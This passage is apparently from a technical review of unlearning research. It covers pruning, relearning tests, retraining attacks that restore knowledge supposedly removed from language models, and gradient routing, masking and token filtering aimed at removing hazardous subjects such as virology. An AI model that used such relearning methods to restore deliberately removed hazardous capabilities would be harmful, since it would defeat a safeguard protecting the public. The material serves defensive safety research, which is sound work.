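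In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons did little harm, and pruning a random half of the neurons did more. Lo and colleagues suggest that the model scored low because its design suits this task less well than DistilBERT's. Random pruning may have done more harm because it removed more neurons from level 0, the vector that enters the first layer. The top half of the ranking included at most about 30 of that level's 768 neurons, whereas a random half would include about 384. Losing half of that vector could damage the output of every layer. A fairer control would remove as many random neurons from each level as the ranking did.

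DistilGPT2 also ended above its starting score, which Lo and colleagues take as a sign that pruning and relearning might improve a model. The extra training is a simpler explanation, since the original model was trained for only three epochs and the pruned one for eight more. Training the intact model for eight more epochs would show how much of the gain comes from pruning.

### Where the concept returned

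To see where the concept went, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining. They divided the ranked list into blocks of 100 and scored each block's saliency, from 1 for the top block down to almost 0 for the last. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons scoring above 0.5 fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. They concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

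The pruning itself could have caused much of this shift. The last layer held 22.1% of the top half, or about 590 neurons, so pruning that half left it with about 175 of its 768 neurons, 6.5% of all the survivors. If the pruned neurons stayed inactive, the last layer's survivors were still more likely than average to take up the concept, so it may have spread to earlier layers mainly because more neurons were left there. Saliency is also a rank, so a surviving neuron can move up just because neurons above it were removed.

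The other two models don't show a clear move to earlier layers. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of the salient neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, although the shares of most other later layers fell. For DistilGPT2, the paper puts the last layer's share before pruning at 25.8% in the table on concept pruning but 7.0% in the table on random pruning. Depending on which is right, the share either fell or hardly changed.

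A second score measures how much a neuron's role has changed. Lo and colleagues took the five words that account for most of the variation in a neuron's activation, before pruning and again after retraining. They converted the words into vectors $w$ that place words with similar meanings close together, averaged each set, and compared the averages:

$$\text{similarity} = \cos\big(\bar w_{\text{before}},\, \bar w_{\text{after}}\big)$$

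A score of 1 means that the two averages point in the same direction. The researchers treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were still among its top five words, along with "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic". DistilBERT neurons that responded strongly to places after retraining also tended to have high similarity scores. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept because they already represented something close to it.

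They caution that this is only a tendency, and some of their other results count against it. Most DistilGPT2 neurons scored above 0.5 whether or not they had learned place names, so high similarity in that model is weak evidence of relearning. In the experiment on people's names, average similarity fell from 0.925 at level 0 to 0.043 in the last layer. Yet the last layer had the highest average saliency, 0.872, so the neurons that responded most to people's names had mostly changed their roles. Five words are also a small sample of what a neuron does, as shown by the neuron whose top examples were nearly all "Schönhe" words.

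### Relearned or hidden?

Two epochs of retraining expose the model to more than 14,000 labelled place names, counting repeats. The original models needed only three epochs to learn the whole task. A model that had lost everything it had learned about labelling places might therefore have recovered just as fast.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that relearning speed lacks a baseline. If a fact returns after 50 training steps, nobody knows how many steps a model without the fact would have needed. Researchers still use such tests. *BLADE* (2026), for example, retrains the edited model for one epoch on the data it was supposed to forget.

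Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain on some of the removed facts and test on others:

1. Choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the removal method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did. If the untested facts return anyway, they must still have been in the weights, and the retraining only made them accessible again. Deeb and Roger compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

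$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the edited model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every tested removal method that preserved the model's other knowledge. None of the tested methods was neuron pruning.

To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers, they also invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the held-out people reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When a model had first learned the birth years through fine-tuning, two of the three removal methods brought the recovery rate below 35%. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the original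 training. This matters for the place-name study, where the models learned the labelling task through fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining can reveal well-hidden facts by building a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden separately, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

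Splitting place names in this way would not be enough, because recognising a place is partly a skill. A model retrained on labelled examples such as "a meeting in Paris" can learn that a name after "in" is often a place, and then label a city that was not in the retraining data. A better test needs a comparison model that never learned the concept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model trained again without the data to be forgotten.

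Researchers could fine-tune a second DistilBERT without place labels, prune it the same way, and retrain both models on the same few labeled examples. If the model that had learned the labels before pruning learned them faster this time, some of its earlier learning had survived. Both models would still retain information about many place names from their original training on ordinary text, so the comparison would isolate only what fine-tuning with place labels had added.

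### Reading the answer from the weights

In a small enough network, researchers can inspect the weights to see whether a concept is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to evaluate logical formulas such as

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \;\vee\; (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8)$$

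Each bracket, called a clause, is true when all of its inputs are true, and the formula is true when at least one clause is. Some neurons in the trained network have large positive weights on the inputs of a clause, so the weights show directly which clauses the network can detect. Other neurons suppress false alarms. Kodama and colleagues treated one or two clauses as the concept to remove and tried three methods:

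- Gradient ascent trains the network to make more errors on the target clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs, either on the target clause or only on other clauses, and checked when it detected the target at least 80% of the time. The table covers formulas whose clauses share no inputs. A distance of 0 means the weights of the clause-detecting neurons point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are at right angles to that direction.

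| Method | Distance from original weights | Recovery, target clause (median) | Recovered from other clauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 epochs | 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 epochs | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 epochs | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method stopped the networks from detecting the clause but left its pattern in the weights almost unchanged. Retraining often restored detection even when the data contained no examples of the clause, which is the sign of hidden knowledge that Deeb and Roger's test is designed to detect. When clauses shared inputs, retraining on the other clauses restored detection even more often, in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and 100% after the task-vector method.

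Kodama and colleagues also tested whether retraining restored the clause by chance. They measured what fraction of each change in the weights lay along the line between the edited and original weights. After task-vector removal, this fraction was close to 1, whereas a random change would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight inputs. So retraining mostly moved the weights straight back toward their original values.

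The distance is weaker evidence that distillation erased the clause. It compares the two networks neuron by neuron, and a network that starts from new random weights would score about 1 even if it had learned every clause, because it would use different neurons. The failure to recover the target clause when retrained on other clauses is better evidence, but the distilled networks also failed to recover it within 60 epochs when retrained on every clause, including the target. Slow recovery can therefore partly mean that a network is hard to retrain.

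### Retraining tests in larger language models

Larger models also recover removed knowledge from data that don't contain it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated text almost completely restored a model's original performance after two removal methods, one of them RMU. Tests that rely only on prompts can miss knowledge that retraining would recover. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B from 78.9% to zero. Clever prompts and coarser rounding of the weights recovered almost none of it, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

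Unlike selective pruning, the methods in the more detailed comparisons don't delete whole neurons. One of the closest to it is KLUE, which trains only selected neurons. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used KLUE and six other methods to remove facts about celebrities from two 3-billion-parameter models. They then retrained each model on a tenth of the removed facts and tested it on the rest. The table shows the accuracy on those held-out facts, which was zero before retraining.

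| Removal method | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 52.6% |
| KLUE (selected neurons) | 57.1% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on facts to keep | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 47.6% |
| NPO (a relative of DPO) | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| SSIUU (their own method) | 14.8% | 4.8% |

Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would score 33%. The scores started at zero only because the researchers tested questions that the edited model had answered wrongly. Only scores well above 33% therefore clearly show recovery. By that standard, the facts came back after KLUE in Llama but not clearly in Qwen. On facts about fictional authors, which Llama had learned through fine-tuning, KLUE resisted retraining better than every other method except SSIUU.

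Yang, Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. After most of the removals, the neurons that supported the answer had lost little of their influence, while others had begun to lower its probability. Training therefore seems to have suppressed the facts more than erased them. Retraining can disrupt the opposing neurons and bring the answer back. SSIUU penalises any growth in these opposing contributions, which pushes training to weaken the supporting ones instead.

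*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation, based on directions in a model's representations rather than on neurons. Existing unlearning methods mostly make changes along the dominant directions, which retraining easily reverses, whereas changes along minor directions last longer.

Pruning avoids adding opposing neurons, but it removes everything a neuron does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls pruning concept-related neurons "often brittle" for removing knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents PISCES, a method that edits only part of a neuron. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split each MLP output vector into features, gives the features for the unwanted concept negative values, and reassembles the vector. A neuron that promotes both Harry Potter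 and cookery could then still promote cookery.

They tested PISCES on 11 concepts and retrained the models on text about each concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions. The scores below are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, edited | Gemma 2 2B, retrained | Llama 3.1 8B, edited | Llama 3.1 8B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
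| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM (trains a small set of added weights) | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT (edits individual facts) | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |

In Llama, models regained less of a removed concept during retraining after PISCES than after the other methods, but even there the model regained most of what it had lost. In Gemma, MEMIT did about as well as PISCES but left the model with only 38% of its accuracy on similar topics, compared with 84% for PISCES. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never known the concepts, so some of the recovery could come from clues in the retraining text.

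Part of the knowledge may also lie outside the MLP layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) looked at the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The vectors for "Hogwarts" and "wand" may share a Harry Potter component that survives any edit to MLP neurons. Their method, EMBER, finds such components and subtracts them, changing the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept. When they combined EMBER with edits to MLP weights in Llama 3.1 8B, the retrained model answered 35% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods and 25% for guessing.

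It also seems possible to make a model resist retraining almost completely without choosing particular neurons. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics with a training method called JensUn, then retrained the model on two of the topics. The model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps of retraining, and 9 of 60 after 1,000.

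## Training a model to keep a concept in neurons that can be deleted

Most removal methods start with a finished model and search it for the neurons or weights tied to a concept. The search can miss some of them or pick neurons that the model also uses for other things, and further training can bring the concept back, as it did with place names. Some researchers avoid the search by deciding before training which part of the network will store the concept. They train the model to keep the concept there, then delete that part.

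### Anchoring a colour

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this on tiny networks that reproduce colours. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector $z$ of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1, and a decoder turns the vector back into a colour. The researchers wanted the first coordinate, $z_1$, to represent red and nothing else, so they added penalties to the usual training error:

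$$\text{attraction: } 1 - z_1 \qquad\qquad \text{repulsion: } \max(0, z_1) \ \text{ and } \ z_1^2$$

Attraction applies only to samples labelled "red", and repulsion applies to every sample. Another penalty stops the vectors from bunching together. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had a "red" label.

To delete red, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed the weights that write and read the first coordinate, then rescaled the rest of the vector to length 1. They also tried pruning, which removes the coordinate entirely. The table shows how much the squared error rose after they zeroed the weights.

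| Colour | Trained with attraction only | Trained with attraction and repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

You would expect an error of 0.33 if the network replaced red with a random colour, so the deletion worked. Without repulsion, deleting red also destroyed cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had probably placed it at the other end of the same coordinate, near $z_1 = -1$. The term $\max(0, z_1)$ is zero there, but $z_1^2$ is 1, which pushes cyan out. A few labels were enough to bring red to the coordinate, but keeping other colours out required a penalty on all the data.

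The table shows the best network from 60 training runs of each design. Deletion was less selective in many of the other runs with repulsion. The networks were also small, with hidden layers of only 10 or 16 units, and colours are unusually easy to label. Fraser and Wielopolski expect more complex concepts to need more labels, and they note that a transformer might carry a concept past an anchored coordinate through its residual stream. After deletion, the encoder might also produce unusually short vectors for the deleted colour before rescaling, which would show an attacker what was missing.

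### One training step

Language-model researchers have instead mostly controlled which weights learn from which text. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the change that would reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is zero, the weights learn nothing from that example.

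Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. A reserved neuron's reading weights $k_i$ and output vector $v_i$ both belong to the reserved part. The training text falls into three groups:

| Text | Reserved neurons during prediction | Reserved weights | Other weights |
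|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Learn | Masked |
| Labelled as safe | Set to zero | Do not learn | Learn |
| Unlabelled | On | Learn | Learn |

Suppose the unwanted subject is biology and the next batch contains an article on cell division. The model predicts each word with all its neurons, and training computes gradients for all the weights. The gradients of the unreserved weights are then set to zero, so only the reserved weights change. If the following batch is about castles and is labeled "safe", the model predicts it without the reserved neurons, which prepares the model for losing them. After training, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero.

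The original method masks the gradients of activations instead of weights. This blocks the training signal that would pass through the masked neurons to earlier layers, so it also disturbs what other weights learn. Output vectors outside the reserved part can still learn from unwanted text, because the gradient of an output vector $v_i$ doesn't pass through the activation's gradient.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

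The main argument for routing is that it also works on unwanted text that nobody has labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If someone has labels for the unwanted text, they could leave it out of the training data instead.

Suppose "mitosis" needs a score of 3 after a certain phrase, and a reserved neuron already supplies 2.7 after training on labelled articles. If that neuron is active when the same phrase appears in an unlabelled biology article, the remaining gap is only 0.3. If it were off, the other neurons would have to close the whole gap of 3. Under plain gradient descent, the change in a neuron's output vector is also proportional to its activation. If the reserved neuron's activation is 3 and an ordinary neuron's is 0.5, the ordinary neuron's vector changes a sixth as much. Most of the knowledge therefore stays in the reserved part.

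Cloud and colleagues saw a related effect in a model with 303 million parameters. They routed the gradients for the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the output directions for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among those most aligned with that coordinate, although the researchers had routed only "California".

They also tested a design with separate MLPs for unwanted and ordinary text, with only one active at a time. When some labels were missing, deleting the MLP for unwanted text did not remove the subject at all, because the MLP for ordinary text had learned it from the unlabelled examples. This is what you would expect if absorption requires the reserved neurons to be active on those examples.

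Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, but the other weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English. This makes the argument in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) too strong. It claims that because a model can always use the reserved weights, it has no pressure to store dangerous information a second time.

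The size of an update doesn't show what the model learns from it, so Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage directly. They hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. With filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition, because the unlabelled text stays in the training data. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

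Routing can also target behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost, but could check which one it had reached in only some episodes. They used a separate module for each goal, and the diamond module alone performed reasonably well even when they could check just 1% of the squares. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, only a removable set of added weights learns from that attempt. The method doubles the update to those weights to make up for the other weights, which are not updated.

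### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, so biology content in articles on medicine or farming was not labeled as biology.

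They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each loss as the share of an unfiltered model's training compute that would produce the same loss, so 100% means the model lost no ability.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
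|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better on other subjects partly because they were trained with the same compute on more text about those subjects. The researchers found a similar trade-off when they removed "Military and Warfare" instead.

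The models' knowledge of biology was also hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues tested this by retraining each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
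| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The whole dataset contained about 137 million biology tokens, so recovery after masking took two thirds as many, which is close to learning the subject again. A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as the masked model. Masking then did about as well as the weak filter, but the masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had left some of the knowledge easy to recover.

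Labels also mattered a lot in the earlier work. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the stories that mention forests or trees. Routing removed more than filtering when some labels were missing, but with complete labels the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on those stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

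### Filtering the training data more finely

The filters in the Wikipedia experiment removed subjects crudely, by dropping whole articles. An article on genetically modified crops might contain one sentence about a hepatitis vaccine, and the filter has to keep or drop all of it. Shilov and colleagues give the example of the dangerous-biology classifier behind EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which removed over 8% of the training data to catch 98% of the unwanted documents. More than half of what it flagged was harmless.

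Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, aiming to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used hundreds of sparse autoencoder features to label a sample of text, rather than a single neuron like the JavaScript neuron used to select training data in Pythia, and then trained a small classifier on those labels. In one version of the method, a placeholder replaces each medical token and the model never learns to predict the original.

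On medical text, an unfiltered model would match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 0.014% of the training compute (one 7,000th). For document filtering, the figure was about 3%, close to the weak filter's 5% on Wikipedia. Token filtering therefore looks much stronger than masking, whose figure was 1%, but the models, subjects and data all differ. A fair comparison would train models with both methods on the same text with the same labels.

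Token filtering depends heavily on those labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more medical text but also removes more useful text. The filter slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not affect scores in science and other subjects.

The researchers could still teach the model to refuse medical questions after removing medical knowledge. After training on example refusals, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals of ordinary requests did not rise notably. It probably learned to recognise unfamiliar text, because it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train it to refuse all medical questions more easily than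 questions about one branch of medicine.

### Keeping a version with the knowledge intact

Filtering produces a model that never learned the subject. A developer who also wants a knowledgeable version for vetted researchers must either train another model or train the filtered one on the missing text later, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient. Masking seems to provide both versions from one training run, the full model and a copy with the reserved part deleted.

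With the strictest masking, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before deletion. It did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, perhaps because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. Shilov and colleagues then reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update the token embeddings and all the MLP output vectors. The figure before deletion rose to 70%, but the figure after deletion also rose, from 1% to 12%, so deletion removed less biology knowledge than filtering did.

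*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method for keeping a concept in neurons that can be deleted. GRAM adds a small MLP, or module, beside each ordinary MLP for each restricted subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A batch of virology text always trains the virology modules, and half the time it also trains the shared weights. Some batches of ordinary text switch on a random module, which teaches the model to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can switch each subject's modules on or off.

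In a model with 800 million parameters, GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models with one training run. Training a model on filtered data, freezing it, and then training a LoRA adapter for each subject is simpler and did about as well. Unlike GRAM's modules, however, the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once.

The larger difference appeared when half of the training data had no labels. After removal, GRAM's performance on the unwanted subjects matched what the ordinary model reached after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters. Routing has its clearest advantage when labels are incomplete. When labels are good, filtering followed by adapters is simpler and also works well.

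### Does it hold in larger models?

The largest model in the masking experiments is far smaller than currently deployed models. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but the training text also grew and the reserved part became a smaller share of the network. Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a model with 700 million parameters, using 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA", and deletion was less selective. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology. The damage became specific to virology only after the researchers repaired the model by training it for 32 steps on ordinary text. After they then retrained it on two virology documents, losses were 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

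GRAM offers the best evidence on scale. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results were close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more of the unwanted subjects in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. However, they trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once, and the 5-billion-parameter model had an unexpected result on the subject it was supposed to keep. They attribute that result to the training settings.

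The retraining test always used about half a million tokens per subject, a smaller share of the training data for larger models, so those models would be expected to recover less. An attacker with more data could do better, even against a filtered model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was a partner in the GRAM research, reports that it has not tested the method at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model. Roland and colleagues did not study later stages of training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that labeling misses. Deleting neurons also doesn't prevent a model from using information in the prompt or information it finds with a search tool.

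### Knowledge that does not separate

Even perfect filtering can't remove what a model learns about a topic from the rest of the data. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and removed topics such as "A Deadline or Time Limit". Filtered models, which never saw the removed topic, still matched on average 78% of the ordinary model's training on it, and GRAM left 77%. Most of what helps a model predict a story about a deadline also helps it predict other stories. The same could be true of a dangerous skill that builds on ordinary biology.

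Absorption may add to the problem, because it can move useful knowledge into the reserved neurons along with unlabelled biology, just as "Oregon" and "Texas" followed "California". This may be why masking reduced medicine, chemistry and the environment to 62% on Wikipedia, while dropping only the biology articles left them at 93%. For example, a medical article that explains how cells divide would use the reserved neurons, so deleting them would remove the explanation along with the biology.

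Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could still give a better trade-off than filtering because it might isolate a narrower skill within a broad subject. To prevent a model from working out how to build a biological weapon, a filter might have to remove so much general biology that the model became useless for research. Routing could keep the general biology and isolate only the last steps. Experiments have not yet tested this, because they have removed whole subjects, languages or story topics. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.
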